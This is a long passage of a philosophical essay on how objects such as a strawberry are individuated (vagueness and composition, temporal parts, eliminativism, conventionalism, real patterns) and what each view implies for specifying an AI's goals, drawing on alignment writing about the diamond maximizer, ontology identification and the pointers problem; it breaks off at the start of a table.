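The fourth premise looks false at first, since there are plainly borderline cases of baldness, and a half-assembled strawberry seems no different. Sider's defence turns on counting. Imagine a universe with just two particles, drifting together. If it is vague whether they compose something, it is vague whether the universe contains two things or three. But the formula for counting exactly two strawberries still works without the word "strawberry", and nothing left in it looks vague:

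∃*x* ∃*y* (*x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z* (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". (Anyone who believes that numbers exist has to restrict the formula to concrete things, or it would be false in every case.) If nothing in the formula is vague, it is either true or false of the drifting particles, so they are not a borderline case.

A parallel argument leads to temporal parts. Sider (2003), in *Against Vague Existence*, asks when there is an object that consists of given things at given times and exists at no other time. He again argues that any answer other than "always" requires an arbitrary cut-off or vague existence. If the answer is "always", then at noon on Tuesday there is an object that contains the whole strawberry and exists only at that instant. Calling this object a temporal part requires further principles about parts, which critics have questioned. But Sider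 suspects that most opponents would give up their resistance once they had to accept that such instantaneous objects exist.

Kathrin Koslicki objected that "there is" might itself be vague. Sider replies by comparing it with "bald", which is vague because it has many possible precise meanings, each with its own limit on the number of hairs, and nobody has chosen among them. Anyone can list those meanings in sufficiently precise words. To do the same for "there is", one would have to say that it covers an extra object, composed of the two particles, on one meaning but not on another. But saying this implies that there is such an object, which settles the question that was meant to be open.

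As Sider acknowledges, the reply assumes that vagueness is always indecision between sharp meanings. Korman rejects this assumption. He thinks vagueness can belong to the world, so that it can be vague what exists without there being something that half exists. Others give up the third premise and accept that one molecule makes the difference, with nothing to explain why. A sortalist can say instead that "there are exactly two things" is incomplete until someone specifies what kind of thing is being counted, as with Frege's stack of cards. That kind would probably be vague, and the argument then could not reach its conclusion. This response seems to me the least demanding, because it requires no further assumptions from anyone who already accepts the sortalist account of counting, though Wiggins himself came to separate kinds from counting.

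The outcome of this debate doesn't affect the number of candidate objects in an AI's model. If the model lists *n* particles, a program can define 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of them, whether or not metaphysicians accept that the particles in each set compose an object.

### Counting worms and stages

Philosophers who believe in temporal parts disagree about which of the objects they posit are the ordinary ones. On the *worm view*, a strawberry is the whole four-dimensional object, extending from flower to compost. *All the World's a Stage* (Sider 1996) defends the *stage view*, on which the strawberry on the plate is a momentary stage. It was white last week because an earlier stage was white and is continuous in the right way with the present one.

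The views give different counts when something divides. Sider's example is a person, but a strawberry plant also works, since gardeners split the crowns. Suppose a gardener divides a plant in two on Friday. On the worm view, the two resulting plants are four-dimensional objects that share all their stages up to Friday, so there were already two plants in the pot on Wednesday. Lewis tried to soften this by proposing that people sometimes count things as one when they merely coincide at the relevant place or time. If two roads merge for a stretch and a walker has to cross that stretch, it is right to tell her she will cross one road.

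Sider answers that the walker wants to know how many stretches of road she has to cross. "Three" is the helpful answer even if the three stretches join up miles away as one winding road. He insists that real counting is counting different things. On the stage view, the pot contains one stage on Wednesday, and therefore one plant, which has two futures. Lewis had excused his odd count of people on the grounds that people divide only in science fiction and philosophy, but that excuse doesn't cover strawberry plants, which really do divide.

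The stage view also handles the strawberry and its tissue, which Wiggins had to treat as two things in one place. On this view, there is only one twenty-gram stage on the plate. "The tissue will survive crushing" is true because the stage has the continuity appropriate to tissue with something later in the bowl. "The strawberry will survive crushing" is false because the stage lacks the continuity appropriate to strawberries with anything there. Lewis treats "could have survived" in the same way, and the stage view extends his approach from possibility to time.

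The stage view has trouble with questions about a period of time. If time is continuous, infinitely many stages were on the plate between noon and one o'clock, and nobody who asks how many strawberries were there wants that answer. Sider concedes that "strawberry" refers to worms in such questions. An AI told to put one strawberry on the plate could therefore count stages, while an AI told to use at most five strawberries this week would have to count worms. Switching between the two is awkward but manageable. It is harder to specify the relation that links one stage of a strawberry to the next, which the worm view needs as much as the stage view does.

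### No strawberries, only particles

The argument from vagueness concludes that composition happens always or never, but by itself gives no reason to prefer "always". Peter van Inwagen takes neither option. He posed the *special composition question*, which, as Skowronski states it in *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, asks for the necessary and sufficient conditions under which some objects compose another. In *Material Beings* (1990), van Inwagen answers that they do so if and only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, organisms, including people, exist, and so do the ultimate particles, but tables, stones and planets do not. He thinks this answer avoids the difficulties that its competitors face.

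Van Inwagen's view leaves no room for strawberries, even before they are picked, because a fruit on the plant is not an organism. Nolan (2010) describes how van Inwagen handles puzzles about brain transplants by denying that brains exist, because the only parts a living thing can have are particles and smaller living things, such as cells. By the same reasoning, the strawberry plant exists but its fruit does not. After picking, there are particles on the plate, many living cells if each cell has a life of its own, and about two hundred plant embryos inside the achenes if a dormant embryo's activity is enough for a life. The cells that are supposed to match in Yudkowsky's request may therefore all exist, even though the two strawberries do not.

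Trenton Merricks also keeps people and drops most other large objects. Merricks (2003), in *Précis of Objects and Persons*, says that there are no statues, only atoms "arranged statuewise", where "atoms" means whatever the microscopic things turn out to be. His main argument, from the chapter *Epiphenomenalism and Eliminativism* (2001), concerns a baseball that breaks a window, but a strawberry that falls and stains a tablecloth works equally well:

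1. The strawberry's atoms, acting together, cause the stain.
2. The strawberry, if there is one, plays no role in how they do it. It is not one of the atoms, and it does not make them act.
3. So if the strawberry causes the stain too, the stain has a redundant second cause.
4. We should not believe in redundant causes unless something forces us to.
5. The same goes for everything else a strawberry might cause, so we have no reason to believe in strawberries.

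Merricks spares people because he thinks they cause some things that their atoms do not.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A detective who has found one culprit who suffices to explain the crime should hesitate to add a second, because the second would be an independent person who happened to be there. A strawberry is not independent of its atoms in that way. Merricks can respond that the strawberry still explains nothing the atoms leave unexplained. Halady maintains that Merricks would at least need an account of causation that has independent support and fits his eliminativism.

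Merricks also infers that seeing a baseball is no evidence that baseballs exist, since the atoms would produce the same experience either way. If he is right, camera images are no evidence for or against the existence of strawberries, and training an AI to predict those images gives it no reason to believe that strawberries exist or that they don't. The AI may still have an excellent reason to *represent* strawberries, since updating one variable for a berry's position takes far less computation than updating 10²⁴ variables for its molecules.

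Peter Unger reached a similar conclusion without objecting to large objects as such. He allowed that there may be something the size and shape of a stone where a stone seems to be, but denied that it is a stone. He reasoned that one atom is not a stone and that adding a single atom never turns something that isn't a stone into one, so no number of atoms makes a stone. Most philosophers reject the second premise and attribute the problem to the vagueness of the word "stone".

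### What "arranged strawberry-wise" conceals

Eliminativists still need to describe everyday situations, such as buying fruit, and they usually do so by *paraphrase*. "There is a strawberry on the plate" becomes "there are particles arranged strawberry-wise, resting on particles arranged plate-wise". The paraphrase is supposed to preserve whatever matters in the original without committing the speaker to the existence of strawberries or plates.

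The eliminativist's strategy of paraphrase runs into trouble with some ordinary sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gabriel Uzquiano's example "some *F*s are touching each other". If the *F*s are strawberries, the paraphrase cannot just mention some particles arranged strawberry-wise, because it has to specify which particles go with which berry. A programmer would use a list of lists, but each inner list treats many particles as a single item, which is what the eliminativist was trying to avoid doing with berries.

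A more basic worry is what the phrase means. Merricks takes it to mean that the atoms are arranged as if they composed the object he has eliminated. Applying this definition requires already knowing what a strawberry would include and when it would begin and end. *Mereological Nihilism and Puzzles about Material Objects* uses this to argue against the view that nothing has parts. The old puzzles about objects return in new forms, which that view does not solve. Any solution to these would also have solved the originals, so the puzzles are no reason to eliminate the objects.

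The five cases bear this out:

| Case | If every fusion exists | If there are only particles |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | One object includes the cap and another omits it | The particles with the cap and those without it both seem to qualify |
| Ripening | One object lasts all week, and others stop on Wednesday | Different particles take up the arrangement in turn |
| Rebuild | One object ends at the crushing, and another resumes after it | The same particles return to the arrangement |
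| Replica | Original and replica are two, but a third object joins one's Monday to the other's Tuesday | Two lots of particles have the same arrangement |
| Fuzzy surface | There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nearly coincident objects | There is no object, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections seem to qualify |

We can't tell from either column whether the rebuilt berry is the original. Suppose someone had named the berry Ruby on Monday. A universalist can say that Monday's plate held at least two objects that shared a stage, one that would end when the berry was crushed and one that would come back when it was rebuilt, and that nobody had decided which of them was Ruby. The eliminativist says that the particles went back to where they were and there is nothing more to know. Both answers have some appeal because they explain why the question feels unanswerable, but neither helps an AI whose owner has asked it to return Ruby.

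Hadamard's conditions can be used to assess what each view implies for the linking problem. Plenitude guarantees existence almost trivially, because however people divide up the matter on the plate, some object corresponds to the division. But it makes uniqueness much harder, because the infridge and the strawberry both exist and people care which one is picked out. Lewis and Sider add that some candidates are more natural than others and so easier to refer to, but this is a theory about meaning that goes beyond plenitude itself.

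Taken literally, eliminativism fails the existence condition. Paraphrase fixes this, but the same choices then arise in deciding what counts as "arranged strawberry-wise". Eliminativists avoid saying that the plate holds 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strawberries. But to say that it holds *one*, they must count collections that overlap almost completely as a single case, which looks a lot like the loose counting that Sider criticized in Lewis.

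### Diamonds

An eliminativist could blame these difficulties on the choice of strawberries as the example. Nobody has specified which arrangements of particles make a strawberry, but a substance with a simple enough structure might give an AI a clear goal at the level of particles. Yudkowsky (2015) tries this with diamond in *Diamond maximizer*, where the problem is to specify a program that maximizes the amount of diamond, assuming vast computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seemed precise, so any remaining difficulty could not come from the complexity of human values.

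The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons (together with its electrons, which form the bonds). The program scores a whole history of the universe by adding up the time that carbon atoms spend in this condition:

*U* = Σᵢ τᵢ

Here τᵢ is the time, measured along the path of carbon atom *i*, during which that atom has exactly four carbon neighbours. The formula contains no term for a single diamond, so nobody has to decide where one diamond ends or whether it is the same diamond as yesterday. The definition still took some care. A reader's comment on the page quotes a version that had "three" in place of "four" and asks about the number. Carbon atoms bonded to exactly three others make graphite, so an AI built to that version could have turned the universe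 into graphite.

With the number corrected, the goal still has to be connected to the AI's model. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, separates two obstacles. The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of or how the AI represents it. The entry illustrates the second obstacle with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts, say, the next bits from a webcam. The programmers know what the predicted bits mean but have no general method for finding carbon in the workings of an arbitrary program.

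AIXI-atomic is a variant that removes this obstacle by decree. Every hypothesis it considers is a simulated universe of classical atoms, as a physicist might have imagined them before the discovery of the nucleus. Each atom carries a number for its type, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A fixed rule translates simulated light into webcam data. The agent can then score an action *a* by

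*E*(*a*) = Σₕ *P*(*h*) *D*(*h*, *a*)

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of universe *h* given the observations so far, and *D*(*h*, *a*) is the number of type-6 atoms with exactly four type-6 neighbours that would result in *h* from doing *a*. It takes the action with the highest score.

In the real universe, this agent eventually observes the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. AIXI-atomic can't conclude from them that carbon atoms have parts, as a human chemist would, because none of its hypotheses allows it. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This hypothesis predicts the webcam's input well, so the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer. Arbital's entry doesn't describe what that would look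 like, but real diamonds would add nothing to the agent's score, because it would treat them as part of the simulation.

The entry sums this up by saying that AIXI-atomic cares only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that are not made of anything else. The mathematics makes the metaphor exact. Suppose we add quantum universes *q* to the sum:

*E*(*a*) = Σₕ *P*(*h*) *D*(*h*, *a*) + Σ_q *P*(*q*) *D*(*q*, *a*)

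AIXI-atomic gives every *q* a probability of zero, so the second sum vanishes. Another agent might believe in quantum universes but assign the same value to everything that could happen in them. Its second sum is then the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. If the two agents agree on the relative probabilities of the classical universes, they will always act the same way, and no experiment on their behaviour could reveal which one disbelieves in the real world and which is indifferent to it.

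The missing step is *utility rebinding*, in which an agent re-expresses its goal in the terms of its new model. The sensible rebinding here is to read "type-6 atom" as "nucleus with six protons", leaving aside disputes about heavier isotopes. This is paraphrase again, and AIXI-atomic shows what happens to an eliminativist who cannot do it. When the agent learns that there are no fundamental carbon atoms, it stops caring about carbon. Arbital's entry describes stating a formula for rebinding as an open problem, but it suggests searching each new model for things made of six of one component, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. That might work for carbon, whose structure can be described in a sentence, but nobody has such a description for strawberries.

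Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the whole difficulty is an artefact of the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition into the AI's ontology by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for anything people really value. An AI that *learned* what a word refers to from its observations could use the same method again after a change in its physics. The objection is strong, particularly now that engineers train AI systems and seldom write their ontologies by hand. But relearning only helps if the original observations were good enough to teach the AI what the word refers to. If the AI could not distinguish the strawberry from the infridge using a hundred photographs from inside a refrigerator, a better theory of matter will not let it do so using the same photographs.

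## Objects individuated by language and convention

English speakers know that "this strawberry" still applies to a berry after someone takes it out of the refrigerator, because they have learned how to use the word. Some philosophers think there is nothing further to know about whether it is the same strawberry. On their view, the world determines where the molecules are and how they move, but our concepts or rules of use determine which molecules make up one object and when a later object counts as the same one. Rudolf Carnap held an early form of this view in the mid-twentieth century. Later versions differ on how much the rules determine.

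### Three individuals or seven objects

Hilary Putnam's best-known example is a world of three individuals, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Most people would say it contains three objects. A follower of the Polish logicians who developed the theory of parts and wholes also counts the three pairs and the trio as objects, which makes seven. Putnam concluded that neither count is uniquely correct, because "object" has several legitimate uses and the number of objects depends on which one is adopted. He called this *conceptual relativity*.

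The two counters disagree about little. Suppose *x*₁ is red and the others are white. The Polish logician says that three objects are partly red and partly white. The ordinary counter says that there are none, but can agree that three sets of individuals contain both a red member and a white one. Likewise, the ordinary counter can restate "there are seven objects" as "there are seven non-empty sets of individuals". Using sets, the ordinary counter can restate whatever the logician reports about the colors.

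A universalist will reply that someone who counts three objects is ignoring four others, while an opponent of fusions will say that the logician who counts seven is treating sets as if they were things. Putnam thought nothing favors either explanation, but his example alone doesn't establish this. Anyone persuaded by the argument from vagueness has a reason to prefer the count of seven.

Putnam first defended conceptual relativity as part of "internal realism", which holds that truth is roughly what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. He later gave up that view but, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never accepted that there is a single correct, mind-independent representation of objects.

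### Disputes about words

The two counters may mean different things by their words. Eli Hirsch, who invented the incar, thinks this happens in most debates about physical objects. *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (Hirsch 2005) begins with an acquaintance who insisted that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If everyone in a community talked like her, the most plausible interpretation of their word "cup" would include glasses, so they would be speaking the truth in their own language. The only remaining question would be whether that language is English, which it is not.

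Hirsch considers a dispute verbal if each side can plausibly interpret a community that shares the other side's view as speaking truly. Most disagreements fail this test. For example, a friend of his thinks that a ball thrown into the air hits the ground much faster than it left the hand. A community that believed this would retract the claim after some experiments, and an interpretation that made the claim true would make their retraction a mistake.

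Disputes about fusions and temporal parts pass the test. Suppose a room contains a brown pencil and a pink rubber ball. A believer in temporal parts and unrestricted fusions says that something in the room is first brown and later pink, namely the fusion of an early part of the pencil and a later part of the ball. Roderick Chisholm, who held that no object survives the replacement of a part, would deny this. But both sides agree that there is first something brown in the room and later something pink. Chisholm's followers can interpret the disputed sentence, as their opponents use it, as equivalent to the one both sides accept. Their opponents can interpret Chisholm's "something" as covering only some of the things that exist, as in "there's no beer", except that his language sets the limit rather than the context of the conversation.

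This diagnosis is called *quantifier variance* because logicians call expressions like "there is" quantifiers. Sud and Manley, in *Quantifier Variance*, divide it into two claims. The first is that each side's answer is true on some meaning of "there is" that plays the same role in that side's language as the unrestricted "there is" plays in English. The second is that none of these meanings is metaphysically better than the others. The variation can't lie only in words like "strawberry", because the two sides also disagree about sentences that count things using little besides "there is", "not", "and" and "=".

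Hirsch adds that because ontologists argue in English, common sense is right that there are strawberries and that nothing is composed of a nose and the Eiffel Tower. This step is less secure. Sud and Manley point out that ordinary speakers may also find it obvious that two things can't occupy exactly the same space at once, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a strawberry can outlast its molecules. If speakers would give up either belief on noticing the conflict, English may not have a determinate answer.

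### Rules for applying a word again

Amie Thomasson gets strawberries without appealing to several meanings of "there is". Thomasson, in *Easy Ontology*, argues from premises that nobody contests, such as that there are two cups on the table, by way of a conceptual truth, to a conclusion about what exists. An argument of the same form works for fruit:

1. There are particles arranged strawberry-wise on the plate.
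2. If there are particles arranged strawberry-wise on the plate, there is a strawberry on it.
3. So there is a strawberry on the plate.

Eliminativists accept the argument's first premise. On Thomasson's approach, anyone who has mastered the word "strawberry" is entitled to accept the second, so denying the conclusion means departing from the rules for using the word.

The rules come in two sorts. An *application condition* specifies when a term applies at all, and things of a kind exist if and only if the application conditions for the kind's name are met. A *co-application condition* specifies when a term applies to the same thing again. Let *A*(*p*, *t*) mean that "strawberry" applies to what is at place *p* at time *t*, and let *R*(*p*, *t*; *p*′, *t*′) mean that "the same strawberry" applies to what is at *p* at *t* and at *p*′ at *t*′. The corresponding *R* for "infridge" is false whenever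 *p*′ is outside the refrigerator. The *R* for "strawberry" and the *R* for "infridge" agree on places inside it, so photographs taken there could not distinguish them. A single example of someone taking a berry out and still calling it the same one would distinguish them.

On Thomasson's view, many claims about what a thing can survive express rules for using words. For example, "No strawberry could survive being made into jam" is phrased as a statement about strawberries, but it conveys a rule against calling the jam the same strawberry. Some of these claims also depend on empirical facts, so mastering the rules is not always enough to establish them.

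Critics object that the account is circular or leads to an infinite regress. The condition for applying "strawberry" mentions plants, but whether there are plants depends on the condition for applying "plant", and so on. Miller (2021), in *Easy Ontology, Regress, and Holism*, replies that neither problem is serious if application conditions are holistic, meaning that terms acquire them together rather than one at a time. Holism seems to fit how people learn words. It also suggests that nobody could give an AI the rule for "strawberry" in isolation, although an AI that learns from text encounters the related words together.

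### Carving up the stuff

Alan Sidelle gives convention a larger role. He thinks the world apart from us contains stuff but no objects, because an object needs conditions for remaining the same thing over time, and there are no such conditions apart from us. Einheuser (2003), in *Conventionalism*, illustrates Sidelle's view with a hibiscus. The plant would survive losing a leaf, but not being dried and woven into a basket. If people had used different concepts, there could have been an object just like the hibiscus except that it would survive being made into a basket.

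On Sidelle's view, science can still discover what things are, because the conventions are conditional. One of them is that if something is a chemical substance, it has its microstructure necessarily. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and this discovery and the convention together imply that water is necessarily H₂O. Wiggins could accept the conclusion, but he would say that the nature of water makes it true, not a convention.

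Einheuser represents a world as a pair (*s*, *c*). The *substratum* *s* is whatever is there independently of the conventions in question. The *carving* *c* is a function that takes a substratum and returns the objects in it. With *s* fixed as the molecules on the plate, one carving returns a strawberry, another returns every fusion, and a third returns only particles. The substratum limits what a carving can return, so no carving returns a mountain from flat ground, and presumably none returns a strawberry from an empty plate.

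Einheuser (2011) used the same idea to answer the grounding problem, the question of why the tissue but not the strawberry can survive crushing when they share every molecule. She argues that people's concepts make the difference. The concepts of a strawberry and of a mass of tissue pick out two objects in the same stuff, and each concept sets its own conditions for remaining the same thing. *A defence of the conceptualist solution to the “grounding problem”* (Zerbudis 2020) answers two objections to this solution, arguing that one rests on commitments the solution doesn't have and the other on denying it resources its rivals use.

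A realist might explain the same facts about usage by saying that the strawberry, the tissue, the infridge and countless other things existed all along, and that conventions only select which of them a word refers to. Einheuser thinks Sidelle says too little to rule this out. The difference hardly matters to an engineer, because the AI needs the same rule whether the rule creates the strawberry or selects it.

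### Strawberries before speakers

One objection to any view on which objects depend on language is that wild strawberries grew long before anyone had a word for them. Hirsch and Thomasson reply that the English rule for "strawberry" doesn't mention speakers, so the word applies to fruit that grew before speakers existed. Sud and Manley trace the objection to a confusion between using words and talking about them. If people adopted the eliminativist's language, the sentence "there are no strawberries" would become true, but the fruit would not change.

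The objection is more pressing for Sidelle, who thinks that conventions are partly responsible for there being objects at all. Critics take him to be committed to claims such as "if our conventions had been different, there would have been no mountains in Africa". Einheuser distinguishes three readings of such claims. With strawberries in place of mountains, and the actual world as (*s*, *c*), they are:

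| What changes | World to consider | "There would have been no strawberries" |
|---|---|---|
| How people talk and think, while we describe the result with our own concepts | (*s*′, *c*) | False |
| Only the concepts we apply to the actual world | (*s*, *c*′) | True |
| How people talk and think, and we describe the result with their concepts | (*s*′, *c*′) | True |

The conventionalist asserts only the claim in the middle row. People mistake it for the claim in the top row because they normally judge imagined situations by their own concepts. Einheuser compares this to a writer in sunny Cambridge who says, "If I had written this in Chicago, it would now be raining here." The sentence is false even if it is raining in Chicago, because "here" still refers to Cambridge. Its falsity doesn't show that what "here" refers to is independent of where the speaker is.

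Another objection is that conventions require people, who are objects too, so the existence of people could hardly depend on convention. Einheuser imagines strict physicalists who think only in terms of microscopic particles. They count as people under our concepts, although their own concepts, applied to the actual world, yield no people.

These replies show that conventionalism is not absurd, but they also make it look more modest, because an eliminativist or a universalist could agree that a different set of concepts would yield a description without strawberries. Einheuser calls the framework a merely formal solution, which leaves open how conventions and stuff interact.

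### Whether each side can state the other's truths

Matti Eklund and John Hawthorne raised a more technical difficulty for quantifier variance. Suppose a universalist gives the name "Platter" to the fusion of a strawberry and its plate, and says "Platter is heavy". According to quantifier variance, an eliminativist should accept that this sentence is true in the universalist's language. But a sentence that applies a predicate to a name seems to be true only if the name refers to something, and the eliminativist believes there is nothing for "Platter" to refer to.

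Hirsch would restrict the principle about names to the speaker's own language. The eliminativist can then say that "Platter" isn't a name, though it behaves like one in the other language's grammar and reasoning. Sud and Manley also describe ways to translate whole sentences. "Platter is heavy" could become a claim about the combined weight of some particles or, using a recipe from Cian Dorr, "if universalism were true, Platter would be heavy". Dorr's recipe is very general, but it requires making sense of what would follow from a theory that the eliminativist may consider impossible.

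Some claims are hard to translate into claims about particles. Call the original berry Ruby and the rebuilt one Scarlet, and suppose they are two different berries. Someone might think that the same particles, moving in exactly the same way, could have made up only Ruby in one possible world and only Scarlet in another. "Ruby exists" would then be true in the first world and false in the second, although the particles don't differ. Sud and Manley, who give a parallel example with tables, say that a defender of quantifier variance can either deny that there are two such possibilities or hold that claims about possibility also change their meaning from one language to the other. The second reply seems to fit the view better, but it extends a theory about "there is" to a much larger part of the language.

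### Better and worse meanings of "exists"

Sider replies that both communities may speak truly while one has a better meaning for "there is". His argument builds on Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others, which means, among other things, that they make for real similarity and appear in laws. In Sud and Manley's reconstruction, Sider first extends naturalness from properties to the meanings of "there is". He then argues that something in the world fits the extended notion, because it would help explain laws, similarity and reference together. Finally, he identifies the most natural meaning as the one our best theories use. Ontologists could then agree to speak "Ontologese", a language in which "there is" has that meaning by stipulation, and their dispute would no longer be about words.

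Each step is open to challenge. The naturalness of properties may already explain everything that a natural "there is" was supposed to explain. It isn't clear how to tell which theory is best when the theories are written in different languages, and several meanings might do equally well. The best theory might not even contain an expression like "there is".

If Sider is right, quantifier variance is wrong about metaphysics. This matters less to someone who asks an AI for a strawberry, because that person is speaking English, not Ontologese. Even if the AI discovered that the best theory mentions only particles, the request would still be for fruit. That might not hold if natural meanings attracted reference even in ordinary talk, but whether they do depends on what settles reference in general.

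### How far the rule reaches

If what counts as one strawberry depends on rules of use, an engineer has to convey those rules, both *A* and *R*, to the AI. The rules divide up whatever is on the plate, but the engineer has access only to the model's representation of it. The link is well-posed wherever the rules apply, provided that the engineer can express them in terms of the AI's model. A new theory of matter does not change the rules, but someone may have to express them again.

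Einheuser notes that our practices are good enough to track objects through the situations we are likely to consider, but that gaps appear when philosophers imagine extreme ones. Where there are gaps, the problem of identifying objects has no solution. An AI that can build strawberries cell by cell may bring about such situations.

Ripening is the clearest of the five cases. Speakers call Sunday's red berry the same strawberry as Monday's white one, and on this view no further fact is needed to make them right. For the cap, usage varies with purpose. The shopkeeper and the cook follow different rules, both of them good, so the AI needs to know which of them is asking. Usage settles that there is one strawberry but not which molecules at its fuzzy surface belong to it, so the berry's exact extent is open. The replica is not the original, since everyone would count two berries on the plate,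 but usage may not settle whether something that never grew is a strawberry. Whether the rebuilt berry is the original is also open, because nobody has needed a rule for fruit rebuilt from pulp.

Someone has to decide the open cases, and none of these theories determines who. Einheuser sets aside the question of whose practices count. To keep her model simple, she assumes that one community fixes the carving, and her example for the actual world is the community of analytic philosophers. The berry's owner seems a better choice when the question is whether a machine has given Ruby back. The owner's decision would determine what the AI should do, but it wouldn't change English. As Einheuser says of an invented word for a female fox, a stipulation becomes a convention only if people go on to use the word that way.

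Alignment writers discuss a related choice as the *pointer resolution problem*. In their example, an eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat asks whether animals have souls. Suppose souls do not exist and the altruist really cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer. One policy is to explain this and translate the question into an ontology the answerer considers better. But the altruist may walk away before the explanation is finished, and the new ontology may be no better. One critic complained that "moral status" is as confused a notion as "soul". The other policy is to answer "yes" or "no", whichever best serves the purpose behind the question, and to correct the altruist's concepts later if more questions follow. This is quicker, but a "yes" may encourage beliefs about an afterlife that the answerer does not share.

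If conventions individuate objects, neither policy is right for every question about the strawberry. An owner who asks on Sunday whether this is Monday's berry should get a plain "yes", since the convention covers this case and explaining molecular turnover would only raise a needless doubt. The convention doesn't cover the rebuilt strawberry, so a "yes" or "no" would make a decision for the owner while appearing to report a fact. The AI would do better to say that the same molecules are back in their old positions after a period as pulp, and ask whether that is good enough. Even a "yes" that seems harmless could matter if an AI gave it to millions of people, because they might start to talk the same way and turn its guess into the convention.

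## Objects as stable patterns in physical detail

English has a word for strawberries but none for infridges, probably in part because strawberries are useful to keep track of. A strict conventionalist can leave the difference as a fact about English, but several philosophers have made this kind of usefulness a test of what is real. They hold that an object is a pattern in finer physical detail, and that it is real to the extent that describing the pattern shortens the description of that detail or helps to predict it.

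### Shorter descriptions

Dennett wrote *Real Patterns* (1991) to show that beliefs can be real without being things in the head. He began with a simpler example, six images of 900 dots each. A program printed the same five black bars in every image and then added random noise, ranging from slight to overwhelming. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead transmit the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. If nine dots are wrong and each takes ten bits to locate, the list takes only 90 bits. The saving shrinks as the noise increases. With a quarter of the dots wrong, even an ideal code needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, and with half of them wrong there is no saving at all. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

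His example of a persisting object is the glider in the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. The glider is an arrangement of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, and the glider soon occupies none of the cells it started in. Anyone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without applying the rule to every cell, as long as nothing gets in the way. A ripening strawberry similarly persists while its molecules come and go.

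Compression does not always favor a single pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next data point. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about whose pattern is right. He also mentions William Wimsatt's observation that an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, whereas an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Likewise, a cook tracks single strawberries, while a jam factory can treat them as tonnes of fruit.

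Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, uses the test to answer van Inwagen's question about when things compose a further thing. Roughly, they do so when their arrangement forms a real pattern. This is meant to count Petersen's cat and his table as objects, but nothing composed of both. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*_U(*x*), the length of the shortest program that makes a computer *U* output the data *x*. The data are patterned if *K*_U(*x*) is less than the length of *x*.

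The length of the shortest program that prints *x*, written *K*(*x*), depends on the computer, since one could have *x* built in and print it on receiving a single bit. Petersen recommends a small computer with no such data built in. He adds that for any two standard universal computers *U* and *V*, |*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*, where *c* is the same for all data. This constant is probably negligible for a full description of a strawberry's molecules, but it may not be for a description of something tiny. Petersen's account covers only a single moment and leaves persistence over time for later work.

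### Objects relative to a scale

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross applied Dennett's idea to everything. Their definition requires a real pattern to support predictions beyond the existing data and to have a more economical encoding than a bit-by-bit list. It also requires that no more economical real pattern yield the same predictions. This last condition presumably excludes the fusion of half a trout and half a turkey, because anything one could predict about it follows from what one knows about trout and turkeys.

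Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists depends on the scale. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* gives the example of a gas, which has a pressure and a temperature, although a few particles in a vast volume do not behave like a gas. A strawberry is a real pattern at the scale of centimeters and days, but at the scale of one molecule and a trillionth of a second, including it does not usefully improve any prediction. Eliminativists may therefore be right that the finest description includes no strawberries, but Ladyman would add that someone who recognizes only that description is missing something about reality.

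The status of individuals is less clear. In her part of *Protecting rainforest realism*, a 2010 symposium by Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, Katherine Hawley points out that the book sometimes calls individuals real patterns and sometimes constructs for "second-best tracking" of real patterns. If they are only constructs, there may be no fact about which berry is Ruby. The book also dismisses questions about exactly where a mountain stops as pseudo-problems. Hawley replies that nobody expects to find the exact edge, and that the serious questions are where vagueness comes from and how to reason with vague terms.

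McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that the compression test cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that all patterns are real. Any dataset *E* can be written as *A* + *R*, where *A* is any chosen pattern and *R* is whatever remains. Suppose the best compression of a video uses the strawberry in it. Someone could add interference that makes a different pattern compress the video better, but the strawberry would be as real as before.

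The argument does show that compressing one dataset is poor evidence about what caused it. Ladyman's requirement that a real object show up in several independent kinds of measurement helps, because interference in a video won't affect the kitchen scales. McAllister's conclusion would restore something like the universalist's abundance of objects, but an engineer can accept it and still ask which patterns are worth using in a predictive model. A pattern isn't worth using if the remainder it leaves is as complicated as the original data.

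### Following one flower

None of this provides a procedure for tracking an individual object. John Wentworth, who formulated the pointers problem, proposed one in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020). In his example, a simulation of a garden tracks every molecule, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. At any later time, a program should be able to draw a box around that flower, render a picture of it without the background, and list the particles inside it. The program should still work when the flower moves, grows or exchanges molecules, and when similar flowers are present. It may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

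Wentworth considers six simple criteria and gives a counterexample to each:

| What the program follows | Why it fails |
|---|---|
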